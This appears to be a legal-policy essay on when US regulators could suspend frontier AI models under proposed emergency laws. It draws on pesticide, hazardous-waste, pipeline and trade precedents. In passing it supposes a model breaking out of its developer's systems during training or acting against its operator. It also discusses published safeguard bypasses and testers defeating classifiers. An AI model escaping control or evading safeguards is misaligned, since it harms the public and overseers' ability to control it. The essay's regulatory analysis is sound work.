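Supporters of early action reply that a regulator who waits for a reliable probability may not have one until after the disaster. Environmental lawyers call this argument the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The judges in the lead case similarly wrote, in a passage that the Michigan court quoted, that regulators must act "even if the regulator is less than certain that harm is otherwise inevitable".

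The reply is strongest when a short-term order would prevent something irreversible, such as a developer publishing a model's weights after an early test suggests the model could help someone make a pathogen. The government doesn't need a good estimate of the probability of harm to see that it should finish the tests before the developer releases the weights.

The argument for precaution is much weaker for a model that millions of people already use, because suspending it is also risky. Security teams that rely on the model to find flaws in their own networks would lose it, while attackers who use another model would carry on. Precaution can't settle a choice between two possible serious harms, as the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued.

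Precautionary measures also need some evidence of risk. In 2002 the EU's Court of First Instance upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed even though the science was incomplete, but it ruled out measures against a purely hypothetical risk. A regulator who suspends a model because nobody knows how dangerous it is should be trying to find out, and should not be able to rely on that uncertainty indefinitely. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could presumably renew an order every 90 days by reporting the same uncertainty. Congress could prevent this by requiring each renewal to describe the tests carried out since the last one.

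### Three readings of "imminent"

Lawyers use "imminent" in at least three senses.

The *near-harm* reading of imminence requires that the harm be about to happen. Its classic source is a dispute between countries over self-defence. After British forces burned the American steamer *Caroline* in 1837, Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, insisted that only a threat leaving "no moment for deliberation" could have justified the attack.

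On the *causal-chain* reading, a danger is imminent if the events leading to the harm are already under way, however long they will take. The International Court of Justice accepted something like this in 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube. The court held that a distant peril could be imminent if it was certain to arrive. Hungary lost because it had not shown that the peril it feared was certain.

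The *last-chance* reading depends on when prevention stops being possible. The Model Penal Code, a draft that many American states have borrowed from, comes close to this reading. It allows a person to use force in self-defence when it is "immediately necessary", which may be some time before the attacker would strike.

The three readings give different answers when a model's weights are stolen. On the near-harm reading, nothing is imminent until the thief or a buyer is about to use the model in an attack, and the government may never learn when that is. On the causal-chain reading, the danger arguably dates from the theft, but the International Court's test of certainty would be hard to meet, since the thief may only want a good model without paying for it. On the last-chance reading, the time to act came before the theft, when somebody noticed that the servers were badly protected. For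 weights that a developer intends to publish, that time is the day before publication. Only the last-chance reading clearly supports an order while the order could still do some good.

The FRONTIER Act seems to have a gap in its emergency power. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "storage" of a model, but the emergency power covers only development, deployment and internal use. If a company finished training a model and left the weights unused on a poorly protected server, the Secretary might have to argue that storing the model is part of developing it in order to use the power.

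A model in training would usually fail the near-harm test, unless it can already act on the outside world through software tools. The causal chain is also weak, because the developer still has to decide whether to finish the model, what safeguards to add and whether to release it. When the last chance to prevent the harm falls depends on how the harm would come about. If outsiders would misuse the model, the government can wait until just before the release and has no reason to stop the training. But if the danger is that the model will break out of the company's systems once it is capable enough, the last safe moment could fall in the middle of the training run, and nobody can say exactly when. Officials who rely on the last-chance reading should therefore have to explain how they expect the harm to happen.

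The third case is a deployed model with a known bypass, which is a way of wording requests, or some other trick, that gets the model to ignore its safeguards. Suppose someone posts a bypass online for a model that could help with a chemical weapon. Under the near-harm reading, imminence depends on whether anybody is about to use the bypass, which the developer's logs might show. The causal chain is complete except for a willing user. The last-chance reading fits badly because the danger continues from day to day, with no last moment to act. An order on Thursday would prevent nearly as much as one on Wednesday, so someone who insisted on waiting for the last chance could put off acting indefinitely.

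In the FRONTIER Act's phrase "a present or impending catastrophic risk", both adjectives describe the risk, not the harm. A risk can exist today even if the harm would come in two years, so on a literal reading the phrase excludes very little. The Secretary could act on the bypass and on the planned publication of weights, and perhaps on the training run. The bill's list of reportable incidents gives this reading some support, because it includes "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which treats the risk and the harm as separate.

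A developer could answer that Congress must have meant the word "imminent" to exclude some risks. Section 8 lets the Secretary skip advance notice only if "the imminence of the catastrophic risk forecloses" it. This suggests that some imminent risks are nearer than others, and that nearness in time matters. The bill does not specify how near a risk must be to count as imminent.

### How pesticide law measures imminence

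American pesticide law answers that question by comparing the danger with the length of a hearing. Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), a company can generally sell a pesticide only if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered it. If the EPA later concludes that the product is too dangerous, it can use three procedures:

- **Cancellation** ends the registration permanently. In a recent case the EPA assumed that a cancellation hearing would take at least 18 months.
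- **Ordinary suspension** stops sale and use while the cancellation case continues, if waiting would be an "imminent hazard". The company can demand a hearing first, which takes about four months.
- **Emergency suspension** stops sale and use at once, and any hearing comes afterwards.

The EPA's hearing rules, in the eCFR's *General Rules of Practice for Expedited Hearings*, distinguish between the two kinds of suspension. If a hazard is imminent but not an emergency, the EPA must notify the company that it intends to suspend the product. According to a brief from the U.S. Department of Justice, only the company, and not the farmers who depend on the product, can then delay the suspension by requesting a hearing.

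A hazard is imminent under FIFRA if using the pesticide during the cancellation case "would be likely to result in unreasonable adverse effects". Effects are unreasonable if the risks outweigh the economic, social and environmental benefits. The statute therefore sets no minimum number of deaths. The risks and benefits are those expected during the cancellation case or, in an emergency, during the few months that a suspension hearing would take.

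A little algebra shows what the period contributes. Let *h* be the expected harm per month, *b* the benefit per month and *t* the length of the hearing in months. The risks outweigh the benefits during the hearing if

*h* × *t* > *b* × *t*

and *t* cancels out. If harm and benefit both arrive at a steady rate, the length of the hearing makes no difference to the balance. It matters when one of them is uneven, for example because spraying starts next month, or because farmers can do without the product for one season but not for five. It also matters because courts require more than a favourable balance. They look for a substantial likelihood of serious harm within the period, and this is harder to show for four months than for 18.

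#### *Dow Chemical v. Blum*

The EPA first used its emergency power in February 1979, against several uses of the herbicides 2,4,5-T and Silvex. Both contained traces of the dioxin TCDD, which harmed the fetuses and newborn young of laboratory animals at extremely low doses. The agency also had a new study from the Alsea area of Oregon, where foresters sprayed 2,4,5-T. Researchers at Colorado State University had used six years of hospital records to compare the miscarriage rate there with the rate in a control area on the other side of the state. They found that the Alsea rate was higher, peaked in June, and correlated with the amount of herbicide sprayed two or three months earlier. They warned that correlation does not necessarily mean causation. Spraying was due to start again in March, so the EPA did not wait for a hearing.

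Dow Chemical and 20 other makers and users of the herbicides asked the Michigan court to lift the ban. FIFRA does not define "emergency", so Judge James Harvey reasoned from the orders that courts themselves issue. A judge can stop someone with a temporary restraining order until there is time for a hearing, then with a preliminary injunction until the trial, and finally with a permanent injunction. Harvey thought that an emergency suspension resembled a restraining order. He defined an emergency as a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the three or four months that a suspension hearing would realistically take, and he listed five factors for judging it:

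1. how serious the threatened harm is;
2. how immediate it is;
3. how probable it is;
4. how the public would benefit from continued use in the meantime;
5. what information the agency had when it decided.

The list does not include milder measures. The EPA came closest to considering them when it assessed benefits, arguing that farmers and foresters could use other herbicides for a few months.

Dow's experts criticized the Alsea study because it counted only miscarriages treated in hospital, and doctors in the two areas might have differed in whom they admitted. They also noted that some hospitals had not supplied all the records and that a single unusual month, June 1976, might account for the result. Harvey conceded that the criticisms of the data and the statistics cast real doubt on the study, and he said he would not have issued the order himself. He left the ban in place because the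 plaintiffs had to show that the agency's conclusions lacked any foundation, and "inconclusive but suggestive" evidence was enough to defeat that claim.

The evidence against Silvex was even weaker. The EPA had no study of people exposed to it and relied on the animal tests, its chemical similarity to 2,4,5-T and the prospect that 2,4,5-T users would switch to it. Harvey called the evidence minimal but upheld that order too. By the same reasoning, a regulator could suspend an untested AI model because it closely resembles a dangerous one.

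#### *Love v. Thomas*

The agency had less success with its next important case. In October 1986 it suspended dinoseb, another herbicide, after preliminary studies suggested a risk of sterility and birth defects. Farmers and food processors sued, and in 1988 the appeals court for the western states held in *Love v. Thomas* that the order was arbitrary. The harm was serious enough, but the agency had done too little work on the herbicide's benefits. According to Crowell & Moring's *EPA’s First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA* (2024), the judges found that it had not given itself enough time, used incomplete economic data and looked only briefly at alternatives. It therefore could not have performed "even a rough and ready balancing".

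The dinoseb order failed on two of Harvey's five factors, the benefits of continued use and the information behind the decision. The EPA had little difficulty with the same factors in 1979, perhaps because Dow and its allies offered hardly any evidence of what a ban of a few months would cost. *Love v. Thomas* requires an honest attempt at a rough calculation before an emergency order, but not a precise one.

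#### The DCPA order of 2024

The EPA did not issue another emergency suspension until August 2024, when it banned all use of DCPA, a weedkiller for crops such as broccoli, kale and onions. The order, published in the Federal Register (2024), addresses each of Harvey's factors in turn.

The main evidence was a study in rats. Thyroid hormones fell in fetuses whose mothers received 1 milligram of DCPA per kilogram of body weight a day, although ten times that dose had no harmful effect on the mothers' thyroids. In people, such changes before birth can lower a child's IQ and impair movement for life, and the family would probably never learn the cause. The EPA estimated that some farm workers were taking in as much as 2.42 milligrams per kilogram a day.

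In judging immediacy, the agency relied on growers' year-round use of DCPA. Residues were still a concern for many kinds of field work more than 30 days after spraying, and drift was a concern more than 300 feet from the edge of a field.

The EPA used a safety margin rather than a figure for the probability of harm. It divided the highest dose that had caused no harm to rat fetuses (0.1 milligrams) by the dose a worker would receive, and wanted the result to be at least 100. That allowed a factor of ten because people may be more sensitive than rats and another factor of ten because people differ from one another. Of the 39 ways of handling DCPA that the EPA examined, 37 had margins below 100 even with the best protective equipment or enclosed machinery.

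The agency then estimated growers' losses. Growers of bok choy, collards and kale might lose up to 20 per cent of their gross revenue. Growers of broccoli planted from seed would lose about 1 per cent if they could hire people to weed by hand, or 9 per cent or more if they couldn't. The EPA expected almost no effect on consumers, because world markets set the prices. This analysis went far beyond what the agency seems to have done for dinoseb, presumably to prepare for a challenge under *Love v. Thomas*.

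The manufacturer, AMVAC, had already stopped selling the product voluntarily. The EPA gave the voluntary halt little weight because AMVAC could resume sales at any time and growers still had supplies they could lawfully use. An AI company's promise to keep a model offline deserves more weight if the model runs only on the company's own servers, since customers have no copies, but the government still could not enforce the promise.

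The weakest part of the order is its timing. The EPA received the rat study in August 2022 and finished assessing workers' exposure in May 2023. If it had begun an ordinary suspension then, a four-month hearing could have ended that September, eleven months before the emergency order. The agency could fairly reply that it spent most of that time discussing safeguards with AMVAC, and that its delay did nothing to protect the workers still exposed. A regulator shouldn't lose its emergency power for negotiating first, but after 15 months it should have to explain why it could not have held a hearing in the meantime.

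#### What carries over to AI

The EPA had separate evidence about hazard (the dose that does harm) and exposure (the dose people receive). Tests of frontier models mostly measure hazard. They show that a model can help with a dangerous task, but not how many people with the necessary skill and intent have access to the model, or how often they would succeed. A regulator can learn something about exposure from usage logs, the number of accounts and records of blocked requests, but the developer holds much of that evidence.

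FIFRA's test would also give "impending" a definite meaning. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has 10 days to apply for a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary has 30 days after that to decide. Under a test like FIFRA's, the Secretary could issue a provisional order without a prior hearing if, within those 40 days, serious harm was substantially likely to occur or an event such as the publication of weights would make it impossible to prevent. The second condition matters more for AI than for pesticides, because published weights remain usable, while a pesticide already in the soil loses strength.

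None of the harms in the pesticide cases would have satisfied the single-incident rule, because they were spread over many fields, pregnancies and years. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power will probably not cover an AI model that harms people in that gradual way. That limit may be right for an emergency power, but FIFRA shows that gradual harm can also be urgent when each month of delay adds victims.

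### The lower standard for hazardous waste

Federal law on hazardous waste requires only that there may be a danger, while FIFRA requires the EPA to find that harm is likely during the time a hearing would take. Under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the agency can issue an order or go to court if waste "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment.

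The Supreme Court considered these words in *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996). The restaurant company had cleaned up oily soil on its land and sued the previous owners for the cost under the Act's provision for private lawsuits. It lost because the soil no longer threatened anyone. But the court accepted that a threat can be imminent if it exists now, even if its effects will come later. A court could easily read "present or impending catastrophic risk" in the same way. The Commerce Secretary's task would then be closer to dealing with leaking drums than to banning a weedkiller.

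It makes sense to treat the drums more severely because nobody is using the waste, so an order to remove it costs money but doesn't take a product away from anyone. Most frontier models are more like pesticides, because an order would hurt many people who use the product lawfully and harm nobody. For a model already in service, the government should have to show that serious harm is likely within a stated period. The hazardous-waste standard better suits the release of weights that tests suggest are dangerous, because nobody can recall weights once they spread, and the public doesn't yet depend on a model it hasn't had access to.

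## Whose lawful activity counts, and how is the disruption measured?

Before suspending a model, a regulator needs to know who uses it, what they use it for and how they would manage without it. The losses can be financial, such as a sale that falls through, or non-financial, such as an ambulance arriving minutes later because dispatchers have gone back to sorting calls by hand.

### Who bears the cost

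| Who | What they lose | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Sales, and research time if the order covers training or internal use | Lost sales minus the running costs it saves; weeks added to research projects |
| Paying customers | Work that takes longer or doesn't get done | Extra staff hours, minus the fees they no longer pay |
| Companies whose software runs on the model | Their own product, and perhaps their clients | Refunds, lost contracts and the cost of rebuilding on another model |
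| Public services and critical infrastructure | Speed, accuracy or the whole service | Delays, errors and people without service, compared with the backup |
| Defenders who use the model against attacks | Software flaws they would have found and fixed | Flaws found per week with and without the model, and how long each stays open |
| Researchers | Experiments, including tests of the model's safety | Studies interrupted, and whether another model would do |

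A regulator can't simply add these losses together. Suppose an architecture firm pays $2,000 a month for a model that saves it $5,000 in staff time, and serving the firm costs the developer $1,200. If the model goes offline, the firm loses $3,000 a month and the developer loses $800, for a total of $3,800. Adding the firm's $5,000 of staff time to the developer's $2,000 of sales would overstate the loss at $7,000, because it ignores the fee the firm no longer pays and the running costs the developer no longer has. If the firm can buy a rival model that saves it $4,000 for the same fee, its loss falls to $1,000 a month plus the cost of switching.

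Finding out who depends on the model is harder. Surveys of whether companies use AI are little help, because a firm that occasionally drafts an email with a chatbot and a firm that routes every customer call through one would both answer yes. The developer's records show how much each account uses the model but not how much harm losing access would do. That harm might be greater for a hospital ward that sends forty requests a day than for a marketing agency that sends a million.

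Some users don't know they depend on the model. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Nikki Bhargava, a technology lawyer at Reed Smith, says that larger companies in particular don't always know when AI functions in their vendors' products have been turned on. Such a company might find out only when the functions stop working. A month after export controls temporarily blocked access to Anthropic's new models, TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warned that a sudden shutdown could threaten business continuity unless a company has a second system ready, but it did not estimate the loss.

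Some direct evidence comes from Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023 after an order from the country's data protection authority. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare the output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered, while use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose.

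A later paper by the same economists complicates this result. Using data on more than 36,000 programmers, they found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Neither result is a good guide to a suspension in 2026. ChatGPT was a few months old at the time, so few companies had built products on it. Tools for getting around a national block would also be useless if the developer had switched the model off everywhere.

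The faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024 is a better guide to what happens to organisations that have no way around a failure. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and Parametrix, which insures against computer outages, estimated that it cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines took days longer to recover than its competitors, which suggests that the loss depends on how well an organisation has prepared as well as how much it relies on the failed system. A regulator that only counts a model's customers will miss that difference.

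### Disputed costs

#### Competitive position

When a suspended developer's customers move to a rival, the rival gains much of what the developer loses. If $30 million of monthly business moves from one American company to another with similar costs, the country loses little beyond the trouble of switching. This is a good reason to leave market share out of an estimate of the public cost.

The company still bears the loss, which can outlast the order. A client that has retrained its staff on another model may not come back when a two-week suspension ends. Courts that apply the fair-balance step of the proportionality test would count this burden. The burden also gives the regulator a reason to treat similar cases alike. If two companies' models have the same flaw, suspending only one sends its customers to the other's equally flawed model and protects hardly anyone.

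#### Rivals abroad

A developer may argue that an order would help its foreign competitors and so threaten national security as well as its own sales. This argument has some force against a long suspension of training, which could set a leading company back by months, but much less against a short restriction on one capability of a finished model, which barely affects the company's research.

Every developer could use this argument against every order, so a regulator should ask for details: how many weeks of research the developer would lose, how far behind the nearest foreign rival is, and which customers would move to it. Some American companies do want foreign models as an option. TechRepublic reports that nearly 200 American start-ups urged Washington not to ban Chinese open-weight models because they feared higher costs and less competition. But their letter is evidence about price more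 than about what customers would do during a suspension.

#### Users who switch to a less safe model

Switching can also reduce what an order achieves. Let *H* be the harm that would come from people misusing the model during the suspension. Let *s* be the share of that misuse that moves to another model, and *r* the harm each such use does there, relative to the suspended model. The order then prevents

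*H* × (1 − *s* × *r*)

If 60 per cent of the misuse moves to a model that is half as useful to attackers, *s* × *r* is 0.3 and the order prevents 70 per cent of the harm. If 90 per cent moves to a model with weaker safeguards, where each use does 1.2 times as much harm, *s* × *r* is 1.08 and the order increases the harm by 8 per cent.

Nobody is likely to know *s* in advance, but a regulator can get some idea of *r* before it acts by giving the likely substitutes the same dangerous tasks. Open-weight models are the obvious ones to test, since anyone can download them. Rep. Lieu said his Kill Switch Act as written would not affect them, though he didn't rule out including them, according to an article on his office's website. As the bill stands, the Secretary could shut down a hosted model but would have no power over an open-weight model that its users download instead.

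The formula covers misuse by people. If the danger is that the model itself acts against its operator's wishes, switching to another model avoids that danger unless the new model has the same fault. If it does not, the availability of substitutes strengthens the case for the order, because customers can more easily do without the suspended model.

#### Profit from an unsafe activity

Suppose a model sells well because it agrees to almost anything, including requests that its rivals refuse. Lost fees from criminals deserve no weight, since their use of the model isn't lawful. The money the developer saved by leaving out safeguards is harder to assess. If a law already required the safeguards, the developer shouldn't be able to count the cost of installing them as a burden of the order. If no law did, the business was lawful until the order, and the developer may have invested in good faith.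 That is a reason to give it more time, or perhaps compensation, but not to leave the danger in place. The losses of lawful customers count either way, because those customers had no say in the safeguards.

Even if the decision to restrict a developer gives no weight to profit, profit affects whether the company obeys. The current House version of the Kill Switch Act would cap the penalty for defying an order at $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year. A developer that made more profit than that from the model would find it cheaper to pay than to comply. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to go to court, which is probably the more serious threat to a company of that size.

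### Pipeline emergency orders

Pipeline law is the closest American model, because it requires officials to consider disruption before they issue an emergency order. Congress created the power in 2016 and gave it to the Secretary of Transportation, who has delegated it to the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA). Section 60117(p) of the U.S. Code's *Title 49* allows restrictions and prohibitions without notice or a hearing if an unsafe condition or practice constitutes or is causing an imminent hazard, but "only to the extent necessary to abate the imminent hazard". Before issuing an order, the agency must consider, "as appropriate", how it would affect:

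- public health and safety;
- the national or regional economy, or national security;
- the ability of pipeline companies to maintain reliable and continuous service to their customers.

The first item concerns the effect of the order, not of the hazard. Closing a cracked gas pipeline in January removes the risk of an explosion, but it may leave a town without heating. If an order restricted an AI model that security teams use, a regulator would count their loss of the tool under this item, as a danger to the public and not merely a cost to business.

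Help to a foreign rival could count under the second item, as a matter of national security. The operator's profit is not on the list. Lost sales matter only if they affect the wider economy or the company's ability to keep serving its customers, although the section does not forbid the agency from considering other factors.

The words "as appropriate", which also appear in PHMSA's own regulation as reproduced by FindLaw, weaken the duty. But the order must explain in writing how the agency took the considerations into account, how it tailored the order to the hazard, and why its ordinary powers were not enough. An order that ignored customers would therefore be open to challenge. Neither House bill on AI requires such an explanation.

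The statute limits the agency to what the hazard requires, but it has no rule for weighing the three effects against the hazard and no limit on how severe those effects may be. If the only way to stop a dangerous leak is to close a pipeline that supplies 30 hospitals, closing it goes no further than necessary, and the agency may do it once it has considered the effects on the hospitals.

#### Consultation and scope

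The agency must also consult other bodies that know about pipelines, again as it "determines appropriate". The trade association for interstate gas pipelines wanted PHMSA to accept that it must always consult someone. The association said that for many pipelines this should include the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which could advise on energy supplies. PHMSA's final rule, *Pipeline Safety* (2019), names no body that the agency must consult every time, because PHMSA reasoned that emergencies differ too much.

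That is reasonable for PHMSA, since other agencies already know a good deal about which regions rely on which pipelines. An official about to suspend an AI model may have no agency with comparable knowledge to consult. The Kill Switch Act would require the Homeland Security Secretary to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither oversees hospitals or power grids. The Homeland Security Secretary would have to report to Congress afterwards on the incident, the actions ordered and the company involved, but not on how those actions affected the model's users.

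Congress intended pipeline emergency orders for hazards that several companies share. PHMSA's examples are a natural disaster, a flaw in a type of pipe, and an accident that reveals an unsafe practice across the industry. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a way to bypass safeguards that works on several developers' models. Continuity of service matters most then, because an order against all the affected companies would leave customers with few alternatives.

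PHMSA uses a corrective action order for a single dangerous pipeline. The factors it must consider mostly concern the hazard: the pipe's age and material, what flows through it, and how many people live nearby. PHMSA can add other factors, but the statute does not mention customers. Congress would have to decide which kind of order to copy. The emergency order factors are the better model because a single AI developer can serve customers in every industry, even though an order against one frontier developer looks more like a corrective action order.

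#### Use and duration

PHMSA may never have issued a pipeline emergency order. It issued none between its first rules in October 2016 and October 2019, according to the law firm Bracewell's note *PHMSA Updates its Latest Enforcement Tool*. PHMSA's *Summary of Enforcement Actions*, with data up to 2 December 2024, does not include emergency orders among the kinds of order it has issued since 2002, but the summary might leave out orders addressed to a whole industry. If PHMSA has issued none, nobody knows how carefully it would estimate a loss of service, or how strictly a court would read "necessary".

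The law limits how long the disruption can last. If a pipeline company asks for a review and the agency hasn't decided within 30 days, the order lapses unless the agency finds in writing that the hazard still exists. If nobody asks, the order can continue indefinitely. PHMSA added a safeguard that no commenter had requested: after 365 days it will reassess the hazard, then either rescind the order or begin an ordinary rulemaking. Only companies subject to an order can petition against it, so customers' first formal chance to object may be the public comment period on that rule.

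### Ways to reduce the disruption

Advance notice of a restriction lets customers make other arrangements. A software company with a week's warning might move its product to another model and lose very little. But someone misusing the model would also have a week to finish. Notice therefore suits a model whose harm builds up slowly, such as one with a fault that corrupts a few records a day, but not one that could help someone make a weapon in an afternoon. A regulator can also stop new accounts at once while giving seven more days to customers the developer has already vetted.

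Exemptions could keep a model running for hospitals, utilities and emergency services. They work well against misuse by outsiders, provided that the exempt accounts are secure. They are a poor fit when the danger is the model's own behaviour, because leaving an unreliable model in charge is especially dangerous in a hospital or power station. Exemptions are also hard to apply, because many hospitals will reach the model through a software vendor and the developer will see only the vendor's account. The exemption would have to cover the hospitals' use rather than the whole account, so the vendor must be able to separate its hospital traffic from the rest.

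The Kill Switch Act lists an earlier model as one fallback. It may be good enough for most work, but it may have the same flaw as the newer model, so someone has to test it first. The developer also has to keep it ready to run, with enough computing power for everyone who would suddenly need it, and customers have to check that their software still works with it. A company that has never rehearsed the switch will probably discover some of these problems during the emergency.

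**Slower operation** is an alternative to shutdown in pipeline regulation. PHMSA's *Enforcement Type Glossary* explains that corrective action orders may require an operator to run a pipeline at reduced pressure. A similar limit on the number of requests to a model would hinder an attacker who needs thousands of attempts, but not one who needs a single good answer. It would also hurt the heaviest lawful users most.

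**Compensation** leaves the order as it is and moves the loss to someone else. Since 1988, American pesticide law has generally entitled farmers to payment from a federal fund if they are left with stocks of a product that the government suspended and then cancelled. Manufacturers get nothing unless Congress specifically votes the money. The same division would make sense for AI, because the developer can reduce the danger and its customers usually can't. A developer could not count on the Constitution to require compensation. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia destroy cedar trees that carried a disease of apple trees, without paying the owners for the cedars' value.

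Paying every customer in full would remove their reason to prepare, so a fund might cover only those who had kept a reasonable backup. Contracts can also provide some protection. Bhargava says that some companies already ask AI vendors for the power to stop a system that misbehaves, and they could negotiate terms for government shutdowns at the same time, such as a refund or help with moving to another model.

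### Does weighing business losses weaken protection?

Critics of economic factors in safety law argue that they favour the regulated company. Its losses are immediate, and it has the accounts to prove them. The people an order would protect usually don't know who they are, and if the order works they never find out. Weighing these factors also takes time. Until Congress changed the law in 2005, the Transportation Department had to ask a court to stop a hazardous shipment, and according to PHMSA the shipment had usually arrived before a judge could act. A survey of an AI model's customers could cause a similar delay.

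Another objection is that, when a product can spread quickly, counting disruption against an order encourages the developer to sign up hospitals and banks before the model has been fully tested. The developer becomes harder to stop as more of them depend on the model. The regulator would then have the most difficulty restricting widely used models, which could do the most damage.

Economic concerns recently loosened safety duties in pipeline regulation. In January 2026 PHMSA adopted a policy that lets companies put off compliance work if they prove that doing it would worsen what the Trump administration calls a national energy emergency (Anchondo, 2026, *Pipeline companies can defer required work, feds say*). The policy is separate from the emergency-order power, but the same agency would apply both, and an administration that wants more oil and gas could read "the national or regional economy"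 generously.

But disruption is often a safety problem too, since hospitals and other defenders may lose a tool they use against intruders. Officials may also hesitate to use a power whose side effects they can't predict, so an order that spares most lawful users may be easier to issue in time. PHMSA's record offers little support for this second point, because the agency had a carefully limited power and seems not to have used it, though it may have had no suitable emergency.

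Much of the disagreement disappears if business losses affect only the choice of measure. Lost revenue would then be a reason to restrict one capability, exempt certain users or give a few days' notice, where those steps are safe, but not to leave an imminent catastrophic risk unaddressed. Dangers that the order itself creates should also count in deciding whether to act, because an order likely to kill more people than it saves is unjustified.

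The remaining problem is the company's advantage in evidence, which Congress could reduce by collecting the information in advance. The current House version of the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to give a licensed auditor access to their records, and the auditor would report at least every six months. Congress could require those reports to list the public services that depend on each model, with the result of each service's latest test of a backup. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have up to 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, and could send the list at the same time. The list would miss some users who reach the model through other companies' software, but the Secretary would no longer have to rely on an estimate that the developer produced while trying to avoid an order.

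## When must a regulator choose a less restrictive measure?

A regulator must choose the less restrictive of two measures only if a law requires it to and that measure protects people well enough. Laws define "well enough" in different ways, so whether a suspension is lawful can depend on a few words in the statute.

### The test in four steps

A government might consider suspending a model that criminals use to write ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

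A regulator should first state its aim and how much protection it wants. "Preventing cybercrime" is too vague, because nobody could tell whether an alternative achieves it. A better aim is to cut ransomware attacks using this model by three quarters, which an engineer can test. The aim can also be too ambitious. If the regulator wants to remove all risk, only a ban will achieve that, and if its stated aim is to keep the model off the market, it has already assumed that a ban is necessary.

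Next, the government lists the alternatives that someone could carry out in time. A filter that takes six weeks to build can't replace an order needed tonight, though it may replace it when the order comes up for renewal. The list should also include combinations of measures. Blocking known criminals' accounts and limiting how many requests a new account can send might work together even if neither works alone.

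The government then asks whether each alternative would give the protection it named at the start. It has to allow for evasion in every case, because criminals will look for ways around a filter and will look for another model if the government suspends the one they use.

Finally, it compares the burdens, including those on customers. The measure that sounds milder may impose the heavier burden. For example, a three-day suspension affects everyone briefly, while restricting the model to approved companies for a year could ruin a small developer whose customers are mostly individuals.

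### Four standards for "well enough"

Suppose that in the ransomware example, a suspension would prevent 95 of every 100 attacks that criminals would otherwise carry out with the model. A new filter would prevent 92 and cause some trouble for lawful users. The mildest option is a watch list, with government analysts reviewing suspicious accounts every day and telling the developer which ones to block. It would prevent 80 attacks and hardly affect anyone else, but the agency would need 200 analysts it doesn't have. The government has said that preventing 75 would be enough.

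| What the law requires the government to accept | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A milder measure that is *equally effective* | Suspension, because both alternatives prevent fewer attacks |
| A milder measure that is *equally or almost equally effective* | The filter, because 92 is close to 95 |
| A milder measure that is *reasonably available* and gives the chosen protection | The filter, because the agency can't staff the watch list |
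| The *least burdensome* measure that gives adequate protection | The watch list, if a court counts only the burden on the developer and its customers |

German courts come close to requiring that the alternative be equally effective. The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington, asked for "equally or almost equally" effective alternatives when it reviewed the law against TikTok. In international trade law, the test is whether an alternative is reasonably available. American chemicals law used the phrase "least burdensome" until 2016, and American supply-chain statutes refer to "less intrusive measures".

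If the government had decided it needed to prevent 95 attacks, all four standards would allow the suspension. The choice of protection level can therefore matter more than the wording of the standard, and courts are usually reluctant to question that choice. A legislature that wants the test to have some effect should require the regulator to state the level in writing before it compares measures.

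#### The WTO rule

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has worked out in some detail what "reasonably available" means. Its rules let a country restrict imports if this is "necessary" to protect life or health. The country chooses its own level of protection and doesn't have to rule out every possible alternative. The country that complains has to name an alternative. The regulating country then has to show that this alternative would protect people less than the chosen level or isn't reasonably available. An option isn't reasonably available if it exists only in theory or would be prohibitively expensive to run.

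The WTO's Appellate Body applied this rule in 2007 to Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres, which are worn tyres with a new outer layer. Retreaded tyres wear out sooner than new ones, and heaps of discarded tyres catch fire and collect water in which mosquitoes breed. The European Communities argued that Brazil could manage its waste better by burying, storing, burning or recycling the tyres. But buried and stored tyres carried some of the same dangers, burning them could pollute the air, and recycling was costly. The Appellate Body concluded that none of these was a reasonably available substitute for the ban. Brazil's stated aim of reducing the risk as far as possible helped its case, because few alternatives could achieve that. Brazil still lost, partly because it exempted retreaded tyres from its South American trading partners and so applied the ban unevenly.

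This division of labour would suit AI quite well, because the developer knows which safeguards it could add to its system within days, and the government only has to respond to the options the developer proposes. But the developer will propose whatever suits it. If asked for something milder than a suspension, it might offer to cut off its free users rather than build a filter that would let them keep access, because the filter would cost more. The regulator should therefore also consider any obvious option that the developer has left out.

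### How well the alternatives work for AI

The AI Kill Switch Act, Lieu's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists graduated measures, but listing them doesn't show whether any would work. Much of the evidence on this comes from developers' tests of their own products, and the attackers in those tests often have less time or motivation than real ones.

**Blocking accounts** is the mildest option, since it affects only the people the developer has identified. AI companies regularly publish reports of accounts they have closed for fraud, hacking or propaganda, so they catch some misuse, but the reports can't show how much the companies miss. A blocked user may return with another email address and payment card, or reach the model through a company that resells access. Blocking is nearly useless against someone who needs only one answer, and works best against someone who needs weeks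 of help, because the developer has time to notice a pattern.

**Adding a classifier** affects everyone slightly. A classifier is a separate program, usually a smaller AI model, that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Developers report that their best classifiers stop the great majority of known tricks for getting past them, but skilled outside testers have repeatedly found new ones.

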